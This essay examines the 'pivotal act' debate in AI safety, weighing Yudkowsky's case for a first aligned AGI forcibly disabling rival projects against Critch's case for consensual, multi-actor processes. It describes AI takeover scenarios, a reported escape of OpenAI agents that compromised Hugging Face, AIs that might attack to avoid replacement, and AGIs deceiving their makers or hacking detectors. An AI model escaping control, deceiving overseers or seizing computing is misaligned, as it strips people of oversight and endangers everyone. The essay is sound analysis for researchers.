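# Pivotal acts in AI safety: could forcibly stopping rival AI projects be justified?

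## What a pivotal act is and which norms it is tested against

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the debate concerns one kind, in which the first group to build a safe and very capable AI uses it to stop every rival project by force, for instance by disabling their computing hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up the term in 2015, and it spread among AI safety researchers from about 2021. Supporters think that without such an act, some other developer will eventually build an AI that kills everyone. Critics, including the AI researcher Andrew Critch, think that planning for one adds to the danger.

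Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), researchers do not yet know how to ensure this in systems more intelligent than people, and they may not find a solution in the few years before many experts expect such systems to arrive.

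### Origin and meaning of the term

Yudkowsky wrote his definition for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon rules out even a great good like curing cancer, because the development of AI would go on as before. For the same reason, it rules out making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers.

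Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if it turns out well and black if it does not. The dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the share by a single point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth having, but Yudkowsky would not call it pivotal, because the game would go on much as before.

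He calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one he asks people not to stretch. He worries that researchers will defend a favourite project as pivotal through a long chain of indirect effects. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would rather write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an arms race. Each link may be real, but the paper would still be only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome.

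An AI that copied fifty researchers' minds into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would pass the test. The researchers would have practically unlimited time to work on alignment, instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed. This example involves no force. Another candidate on Arbital is enhancing human intelligence far beyond today's best minds. Only one entry on the list, preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, comes close to what most people now mean by a pivotal act. Yudkowsky adds that he hopes the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable.

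Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters. An unaligned AI that took over the universe counted as a pivotal event because it would settle the future permanently. This made simple questions ambiguous. For example, the answer to how hard pivotal acts are depended heavily on whether ways of destroying the world counted. That November an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, revised the page so that the term covered only good events, those that settle a win or drastically raise the probability of one. The bad ones were renamed "existential catastrophes".

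By then the term's meaning was already changing in another way. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, first heard people discuss pivotal acts in 2020 and saw the term spread when MIRI released a series of conversations on AI risk the following year. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon suspects that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition, and complains that they use it for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. Under the original definition, delay alone is not enough, because the world could be in the same position a generation later. Several commenters replied that a delay can still qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time, such as ten years in which to solve alignment, or if it can last until alignment is solved.

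One commenter under Raemon's post argued against keeping the term "pivotal act" because it draws an artificial line across a continuous range of actions and tempts people to imagine heroic deeds, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence. Another replied that AGI is new in history, and that people relying on a rule of thumb about complex systems would get no warning of an exception. That point is fair, but it does not establish that AGI is an exception.

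### "Burn all GPUs" and the narrower sense

The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not advocate burning them. He described the example as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" an AI would need to keep anyone else from destroying the world soon afterwards.

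He tests proposals for making AI safe by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. Many fail immediately, he argues, because the system is either too weak for the task or strong enough that it is no longer easy to align. He thinks shutting down every GPU would be a poor plan, because tiny machines would have to hunt for chips across the whole planet, an open and very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He also wanted an example he could disown, since people could not respectably propose in public any of the sufficient acts he knew of.

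Critch, unsure how to take the passage, wrote in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that it could be read as advice to AGI developers to plan on burning other people's GPUs. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he had chosen the phrase "to be frank about these things being scary", and that vague proposals only sound gentler. Burning GPUs is therefore an illustration, but *AGI Ruin* is serious in arguing that the first developers of AGI must carry out some pivotal act while they are still few, and that no weak act would be enough.

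Critch gave the clearest account of the narrower sense. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he describes people who believe that the best or only way to reduce the risk of extinction is for an aligned AGI team to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". He had met at least a dozen people who said this seriously, and more who joked about it ambiguously. He added that the leading companies (he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not seem to share the view.

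By "forcibly" Critch means "methods that violate or threaten to violate private property or public communication norms". He gives four kinds:

- cyber sabotage, which means breaking into competitors' computer systems and destroying their data;
- physical sabotage, which means destroying hardware that AI depends on, without directly harming any human;
- social sabotage, in which an AI generates mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means;
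- threats, in which the leading group demonstrates such powers and then bargains with its competitors to shut down "or else".

This covers much more than bombs and soldiers. A media campaign damages no machines, and a court or legislature would order the closure. An intrusion into a data centre may leave the building and everyone in it unharmed. Whether such an act is permissible therefore depends heavily on which rule one applies.

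### Three norms

The oldest relevant rule concerns striking first. Many states and lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked if the attack is imminent, which they call anticipatory self-defence. The classic formula goes back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters. Daniel Webster, then US Secretary of State, later wrote that the circumstances must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation" (quoted in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, 2026). On a broader reading, an attack is imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. Federica D'Alessandra explains in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that a "last window" defence of those strikes would depend on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon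 at the time. Force against a threat that may develop later is preventive, and the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, as summarised by Just Security, holds that states have no right to use it.

Non-intervention is the rule of international law that no state may coerce another in matters that the other state is free to decide. Economic policy is the usual example of such a matter, and whether to allow an AI industry would seem to be another. Even nonviolent coercion, well short of an armed attack, can break the rule, but argument and criticism do not. Like the law on self-defence, the rule binds states, so whether a private company's act breaks it depends partly on whether the company's government is responsible for the act.

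The norm of respecting boundaries comes from AI research and would bind the AI itself. Critch uses "boundary" to mean, roughly, what separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings, causally and not only by convention. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall and a national border. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, hopes to build a safety rule on the idea. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives his aim as formal injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. The rule must allow for consent, or an overzealous AI would stop surgeons from operating on consenting patients. The degree of damage also matters, and *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*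 distinguishes violating a boundary, such as by stealing an object from someone's house, from destroying it, such as by burning the house down.

### The two-laboratory case

These norms are easier to compare when applied to one hypothetical case. Laboratory A has an AGI that it has good reason to think is aligned. Laboratory B, in another state, is nine months behind. A estimates a 20% chance that B's system will kill everyone. A can use its AGI to disable B's hardware without hurting anyone. The numbers are invented, and the case is not a forecast of how any real race will go.

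A could make its decision at any of three stages. At the planning stage, B intends to build an AGI and is working out how, but has not started training it. At the training stage, B is training the system, which has not yet done anything to anyone. At the escape stage, the system has escaped B's control and is attacking others. The 20% is A's estimate from before the system exists. At the escape stage, the attack is already happening, and the uncertainty is about how far it will go.

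Something like the escape stage has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Nobody needed to disable its hardware from outside. A worse escape might leave less time for the company to pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents beyond human control that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Switching off the laboratory where such agents started might no longer stop them.

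The case favors A by assuming that A's confidence in its own system is justified, though alignment is unsolved, and that the act will injure no one. Under those assumptions, the act appears to prevent far more harm than it causes. With about eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of killing everyone means 1.6 billion expected deaths, compared with the loss of some machines and whatever good B's system might have done.

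But the 20% is A's own judgement of a competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the name "benevolent preemption" to a pattern of reasoning already common in the race to AGI. A developer believes its rivals' safety measures are strictly worse than its own, and concludes that catastrophe is more likely unless it builds AGI first. It then sees a "saviour premium" on top of the ordinary rewards of winning, which is the value of averting ruin by keeping a rival from deploying AGI. Every developer can reason this way about every other. When they all do, the race speeds up and the total risk rises, even if each is sincere.

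That analysis deals with the rush to be first. In the two-laboratory case, A has already won, and the same belief now bears on whether to attack B. B may well think that A's system is the dangerous one. Its engineers could estimate that risk too, and nothing in the case implies that their estimate would be lower than 20%.

Disabling B's hardware once would not be a pivotal act on the original definition, because B could buy more chips and other laboratories would follow. A would have to keep disabling the hardware of B and each of these laboratories until somebody found a way to make AGI safe whoever controlled it.

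## The argument that only a forceful act would be enough

Supporters accept such a drastic plan because they expect everything milder to fail. Yudkowsky gives most of their reasoning in *AGI Ruin*, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AGI that is not aligned could kill everyone.
2. Building one safe AGI does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one.
3. No AI that is weak enough to be safe for that reason is strong enough to stop the others.
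4. So the first group with a safe AGI must use it forcefully to stop the others, while few groups have one.

The premises imply only that the first safe AGI must do something powerful, and a powerful act need not be forceful. To reach the conclusion, a supporter must also show that no peaceful act would be enough.

### Whether an AGI could kill everyone

Yudkowsky starts from AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason for AGI to stop at the human level either. In his usual illustration, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades somebody to mix the products. These assemble into microscopic machines, which multiply, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody would survive to learn from the mistake, so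 the developers of the first system this capable would have to align it on the first try.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI) points to an obvious difficulty with that picture. It argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because it would still need people to run power stations and chip factories. But an AI that understood this could wait until machines did the work, and one that did not might kill everyone anyway. The objection is therefore more about when the danger would arrive than whether it would.

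The premise does not depend on microscopic machines, or even on superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. This scenario is easier to believe, though it would probably take longer and give people more chance to notice.

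### Whether one safe project would be enough

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. A leader that builds only a weak, harmless system therefore does not remove this danger. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If all the large developers held back together, they would gain time, but smaller and smaller groups would become able to build AGI unless progress in both chips and software stopped.

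Dangerous skills do spread in this way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The ability to break into a browser is far short of the ability to destroy the world, but a few years earlier even that took specialists.

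But safe methods can spread too. Laboratory A could give laboratory B the method it used to align its own AGI. B's engineers do not want to die, so they would have good reason to adopt a method that is quick and cheap to use, and B's system would then be safer without any force. This fails if the method is slow or expensive, if B suspects a trick, or if some later developer does not care about safety. Yudkowsky expects that some will not care. In 2022 he complained that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were running some of the large laboratories.

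The risk of a failure grows with the number of developers. Suppose each one has a 95% chance of adopting the method properly, independently of the rest. With B alone, the chance of a failure is 5%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. Sharing the method might therefore work well for B but poorly for all the developers who come after B.

### Why a weak AI would not stop the others

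A "pivotal weak act" would use an AI too limited to be dangerous, and would still prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky maintains that there are no such acts. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- The rivals do not want anyone to stop them, and they are about as capable as the people who would like to. If those people could manage it without AGI, they could do it today.
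- They therefore need an AI that can find and carry out something they could not have worked out themselves.
- Preventing every other AGI from coming into existence means changing a great deal of the world, which takes a lot of power.
- An AI with that much power cannot owe its safety to weakness. The methods by which it solves the intended problem will also solve others, just as nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones.
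- Its makers must therefore run a system that could kill everyone, and rely on having designed it not to. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the conditions that keep it stable.

His example of a proposal that is too weak is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He grants that this would be "cool" but says Facebook's laboratory would keep developing AI regardless. The makers of a stronger system could not rehearse a forceful act. Training usually involves a very large number of failures, but people would notice the first failed attempt at burning all GPUs, so the makers could not keep trying.

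In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes the passage on weak acts and agrees with it, but draws the opposite lesson. He thinks that if any single actor able to transform the world is dangerous, nobody should encourage single actors to try. He would rather have many states and companies each do part of the work.

The weakest point in Yudkowsky's reasoning is his claim that people would already have acted if they could. People leave many possible things undone because they are not yet frightened or organised enough. A legislature could close a laboratory without superhuman thinking, and a convincing demonstration of danger might persuade it to. Yudkowsky also notes that people have searched for a weak act and not found one, which is a reason to doubt that one exists but not proof.

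Sabotage also takes less intelligence than it seemed to in 2022. If a downloadable model can break into browsers for $1,000, an AI well short of superintelligence might be able to disable one laboratory's computers for a week. Keeping every laboratory's computers disabled for years seems much harder, so the case against weak acts is strongest when the effect has to last.

### How long the act would have to last

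A participant in the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* doubts that such a strike would leave the world obviously better off ten years later. Another replies that it depends on how soon one expects disaster. For someone expecting AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would mean five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. This assumes that research continues. After a nuclear attack on their chip factories, states would probably rebuild them under military guard, and alignment researchers in different countries might struggle to work together.

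Destroying chips but leaving the factories standing would gain less time. To stop developers replacing the chips, A's AGI could leave behind machines that destroy each new GPU, but developers would then look for hardware that the machines did not recognise. Suppose ordinary processors were 20 times worse than GPUs for training AI, and better hardware and software halved the cost of training every 16 months. Developers would make up the difference in a little under six years. It could take much longer, because much of the usual improvement comes from experiments they could no longer afford. Still, A would eventually have to extend its ban from GPUs to computing in general.

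A would also make enemies of most governments, whose companies, hospitals and armed forces use the same chips. These governments would try to seize or destroy A's laboratory. To continue, A would have to persuade them to accept its rule over computing or hold off their armed forces. Either way, A would hold the powers of a government worldwide, because it would decide which machines people may own, inspect those machines, and punish owners who disobeyed or disable their machines.

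Yudkowsky has raised the same problem against Critch. Critch describes an "AI immune system" as an example of a good outcome that many institutions could bring about together. It would consist of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. In a comment, Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. A would have to answer the same questions about its own plan.

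Enforcement might fail even if everyone accepted it. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be large, complicated and frequently updated, so a sufficiently capable AI could probably hack it. A third asked what would happen if the emitters were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. In that case, a false alarm would lead to an attack on a foreign country.

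### Whether a limited task makes alignment easier

A pivotal act is appealing partly because it seems to require solving less of the alignment problem. A fully trustworthy AI would need to understand what people value and act well in situations nobody foresaw, while an AI that only destroys chips would need just one goal, and its makers could switch it off afterwards.

The need for lasting enforcement removes much of this advantage. For years, the AI would have to decide which machines are dangerous, whether to spare a hospital's computers, and how to respond when a government hides a data centre or fights back. Even with a narrow goal, it would have to deal with almost everything people do. An AI that could do all this safely does not look much easier to build than one people could trust in general. The limited task keeps some advantage if A's AGI only monitors and reports while people make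 the decisions, provided they can understand its reports and still overrule it.

Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This low standard makes sense if, as he expects, a powerful AGI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. It would be far too lax in the two-laboratory case, where leaving B alone carries a 20% risk. A system with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet the standard, and using it would be more than twice as dangerous as leaving B alone.

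The two-laboratory case avoids this problem by assuming that A's confidence in its system is justified. Without that assumption, A has to add the risk from its own system to the danger that remains afterwards. Suppose using its AGI for the act carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that if all goes well, A's control of the world's computing cuts the danger from other projects from 20% to 10%. The total risk is then 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%, which is one percentage point lower than if A had not acted.

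### Emulated researchers as an alternative

Arbital's example of copying researchers' minds into computers would be powerful without being forceful. At 10,000 times normal speed, B's nine-month delay would give the copies 7,500 years to work on alignment. They might finish long before B did, and A could offer B the result. Some of the work would go more slowly, since experiments on large AI systems would still be limited by the speed of the hardware.

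A common objection to emulating human researchers is that the technology would come too late. A computer that can run a human mind can run an AI at least as capable, so by the time anyone could emulate researchers, somebody would probably have built a superhuman AI already. If A asked its AGI to develop the technology first, A would again depend on aligning a powerful system, because an AI that understands the brain well enough to copy it would have to be very capable.

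The copies might also change. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* says their own values have changed over the past ten years, and expects a much faster copy to diverge quickly. At 10,000 times normal speed, ten years of experience would pass in about nine hours. Someone replied that people usually endorse how they have changed. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the endorsement comes from someone who has already changed, not from the people who authorised the copying.

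Emulation might not avoid force either. The same post suggests that a small team of early emulations might perform a pivotal act. If B refused their solution, the emulations would face the same choice A originally did, but they would have thousands of years to think about it and might take a different view of what they owed everyone else.

### Defence instead of prevention

A could also leave B's project alone and prepare the world to survive it. A could use its AGI to repair software, watch for attacks and strengthen defences against engineered diseases. Whether this would be enough depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

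Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that AGIs outside human control would have advantages over good ones. They could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also would not have to coordinate many people with different beliefs and goals. On this view, a defender with an equally capable AGI could still lose, because the defender would have to obey laws and get permission and the attacker would not.

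Max Ra, a commenter on Byrnes's post, asked whether these advantages would outweigh everything else. The commenter expected people to be very hostile to any AGI they hadn't verified to be good or had caught lying or stealing. An AGI that nobody will trade with or host has fewer resources than one that cooperates. But this helps only if people can detect the lies, and Byrnes's concern is that a capable AGI would lie well.

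The first attacks may also come from AI systems too weak to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect this. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Another might want something short of taking over the world, or overestimate its own strength. These early failures would show people what to defend against. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a warning of this sort.

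The Firefox test is less encouraging. GLM 5.3 found a way into Firefox by studying repairs that had not yet reached users, which revealed the weaknesses. Defenders could respond by delivering repairs faster, but they could not respond as quickly to a new disease, because they would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Defence is a reasonable plan if the first serious attack is survivable, but Yudkowsky's central claim is that it would not be.

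It is also hard for defence to look sufficient if A counts only deaths and hardware, because the attack will then seem justified at almost any level of risk. If A's preparations cut the risk from B from 20% to 5%, the expected deaths fall from 1.6 billion to 400 million, which still outweighs the loss of some machines. The reduction in risk matters once A also counts the dangers of the attack itself and the years of enforcement that would have to follow.

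### How large leads were in late 2026

The argument also assumes that the first group to build AGI will be far enough ahead to police every rival. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all of them.

The leading public models were very close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. In November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

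Models that tie on one scale can still differ in particular skills. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 was close to being able to police the world's computers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

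The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released, so public models do not settle the matter. The best evidence on progress inside one of these laboratories is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

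The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check how far ahead the company is. That reason suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could catch up partly by learning what it knows.

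In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the same evaluator but not on this assessment, considers what would happen if the speed-up compounded, with each better AI producing the next one sooner. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A small lead could then become a large one. If B follows the same path as A nine months later, and A's pace has doubled, A will do 18 months' work at the old pace before B reaches the point where A is now. But if B's pace doubles at the same time as A's, B will reach that point in four and a half months. The near tie between public models fits the second case better, but a laboratory could still be pulling ahead with models it hasn't released.

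Even a large lead in capability might not let A overpower a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the disagreement. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Sceptics add that even brilliant designs must still go through procurement and production.

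A's likely lead also depends on where B is. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. An American laboratory is therefore more likely to have a long lead over a Chinese rival than over another American one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the two top models, are both American, and their own government could order either to stop. If B is in China, A might really have its nine months, but in that time it would have to design, build and spread whatever it needed to enforce its ban against a state with nuclear weapons.

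## What follows from planning such an act, and the alternative of many actors

A laboratory planning to attack the world's computing would have to recruit and prepare for years while other companies and governments watched. Critch's main objection in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is that an institution that intends to stop its rivals by force does harm during this period, long before it has an AGI. He argues that supporters overlook this harm because they consider only the act.

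### How the intention could do harm

A laboratory planning such an act must first hire people who will accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to distrust other institutions, which will then not want to work with them. In the two-laboratory case, this distrust would make a peaceful solution harder. If B knew that A had planned for years to destroy B's hardware, B would have good reason to suspect a trick when A offered to share its alignment method.

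He also expects distrust inside the laboratory. As the laboratory grows, its staff no longer all know each other, and some leave for other employers. A new colleague who questions the plan may look like someone who would betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to worry about staff who are willing to break into a competitor's property for the greater good. Acting on their own idea of the greater good, they might also walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

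If the laboratory did build a powerful AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it at once, because they would have worked towards this moment for years and would want to act before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. But they would need time to find out whether the AGI was deceiving them.

The last harm is fear among rivals. People change jobs and talk, so other laboratories would hear of the plan. Their staff might fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure someone. They would also expect to lose any say over the future, including over how to make AGI safe. Critch thinks they would become desperate to build AGI first and take more risks to do it.

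A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum modelled this as a game between two equally capable laboratories. Suppose each one's AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which counts as −1. If nobody builds AGI, that counts as 0. Building the first safe AGI is worth 1 to a laboratory, and seeing its rival build it is worth 0.8. One laboratory is already racing, and the other must decide whether to join:

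- If the first AGI will immediately stop the second, only one system ever runs. Staying out is worth 0.44 (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2). Joining gives an even chance of winning, so it is worth 0.52 (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2).
- If neither can stop the other, joining means that both systems run, and the chance that both are safe is only 64%. Staying out is still worth 0.44, but joining is worth about 0.22 (0.64 × 0.9 − 0.36).

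The prospect of a pivotal act makes it worth joining the race. If only the winner's system will run, a second competitor adds no danger of its own, so any advantage from winning, however small, is reason enough to join.

If both laboratories would race anyway, for money or prestige, supporters can point out that the total risk in the same game is 36% when both systems run and 20% when the first stops the second. In this model, planning the act does harm only if it draws in laboratories that would have stayed out or makes those already racing more careless. A commenter under Critch's first post doubted that planning would have much effect, because laboratories already have more than enough reasons to race. The commenter added that rivals might fear a pivotal act even if nobody planned one, since an aligned AGI might decide for itself to prevent the end of the world.

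### Evidence from the founding of OpenAI

No leading laboratory has announced a plan to destroy its rivals' hardware, so nobody has seen how others would react. The closest evidence is what people did when they feared that one company would control AGI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

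Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be really bad if Google's DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. His impression of DeepMind's attitude was enough to alarm him, even without any plan by DeepMind to attack anyone.

The emails also show haste. OpenAI (2024) published several of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In one, Musk guesses that within two or three years DeepMind's chance of success will probably pass 10%, and he wants the company to have "a high sense of urgency". In another, from 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever lists what OpenAI needs to build safe AGI, including the best AI results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

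By then the founders had begun to distrust each other. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", as *OpenAI Email Archives* records. They objected to a structure that could make him the dictator, with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In the same email, they questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. Musk resigned as co-chair in early 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

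Elon Musk now thinks that founding OpenAI to offset Google backfired by speeding up the AI race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic, which became a leading developer after its founders left OpenAI. He said they had lost trust in Altman's leadership.

This is close to what Critch predicted. People who feared that one group would control AGI founded another group, and distrust within that group helped lead to more. But money and ambition would also have led people to start new groups. OpenAI selected the emails it published to support its side of a lawsuit, and Musk owns a competitor. The history also fits the commenter's view that laboratories need no extra reason to race, because all this happened without anyone announcing a pivotal act. An open plan to attack rivals would probably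 have frightened them more, but the emails don't show how much more.

### Who should be able to shut down hardware

Critch agrees with supporters about the danger from other projects, but he would say that the *world* allows these projects to continue, whereas supporters say that the first *group* allows it. By phrasing it this way, supporters already assume that only the first group could act.

He thinks their reasoning goes wrong here, because a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and these people can help bring in regulation. The company therefore does not have to do everything itself, at the last minute, by force.

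Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear pulse emitters, which would cause less damage than explosives. People could use them against an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or against a country that was developing one unsafely. But he objects to AGI laboratories planning to build such devices. In the two-laboratory case, he might accept destroying B's hardware at the escape stage, and perhaps earlier, if someone other than A had planned it.

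Critch first wrote that the company's evidence could support "legitimate" global regulation. A commenter complained that the word blurred several claims, such as that a thing works and that an authority has approved it. Critch agreed and instead described regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors". His test is therefore how many parties have agreed, so a government acting alone would not automatically pass.

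Critch calls reaching a decisive result in this way a "pivotal process". In his example, the "AI immune system", some companies and states might design the pulse emitters while others installed them in their own territories and made the internet more secure. If one institution imposed the same network on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. Critch thinks the shared version is safer because it can happen piece by piece, which would let people notice a mistake in one country before others copied it. He also thinks it is easier, because the participants would not keep alarming everyone else or need to recruit people who think like "villains", a term he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He does not predict that it will succeed.

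Besides asking who would control the emitters, Yudkowsky thought the proposal was too vague to judge. He asked what a "way more secure" internet meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite every system so that nobody could break in, even by exploiting flaws in memory chips. A commenter who knew about hardware answered that people can already build computers that are nearly impossible to hack, by running only fixed code, accepting few inputs and having several copies check each other's results. The commenter said this could work for an emitter, but not for the complicated software that decides when to fire. The commenter also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would still need an explosive warhead, so the "immune system" might be a network of missiles.

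Yudkowsky is right that the example involves coercion. If a country refuses to take part, the others must either let rogue AI run there or use force. But there would be less coercion than under A's plan, which nobody except A has agreed to. States that joined would have agreed to the emitters on their own territory, so only those that refused would face force.

Another commenter suggested also getting the laboratories' consent, through a contract signed in advance. Each would promise to stop developing AGI if the first to succeed asked it to, and to treat the others well if it succeeded first. A would then need force only against developers who had refused to sign or had broken their word. If B had signed, disabling its hardware would look more like enforcing an agreement than like sabotage. But B would have to trust A's promise, and the OpenAI emails suggest that such trust is hard to keep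 even among the founders of one company.

### Whether governments would act

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, in some cases making it more dangerous, so that scientists can study it. In 2022 Yudkowsky told Critch that Critch's plan for emergency shutdowns sounded "obviously impossible in real life", and challenged him to get this research banned first, since that should be much simpler. Wentworth made the same comparison, arguing that the world already had plenty of ideas for regulating the research and frightening demonstrations of what it could do, but had not banned it. He added that people understand plagues better than misaligned AI, and that there is far less money in making viruses more dangerous. He asked how a demonstration by an AI company would lead governments to act together when the demonstrations with viruses had not.

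The United States did, however, pause funding for some of the research from 2014 to 2017. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee about a series of American policies on risky pathogen research, each of which took years to develop and involved many experts and interested groups. These policies show that governments can regulate a dangerous technology without banning it, but B is only nine months behind A, which is less time than any of the policies took to develop.

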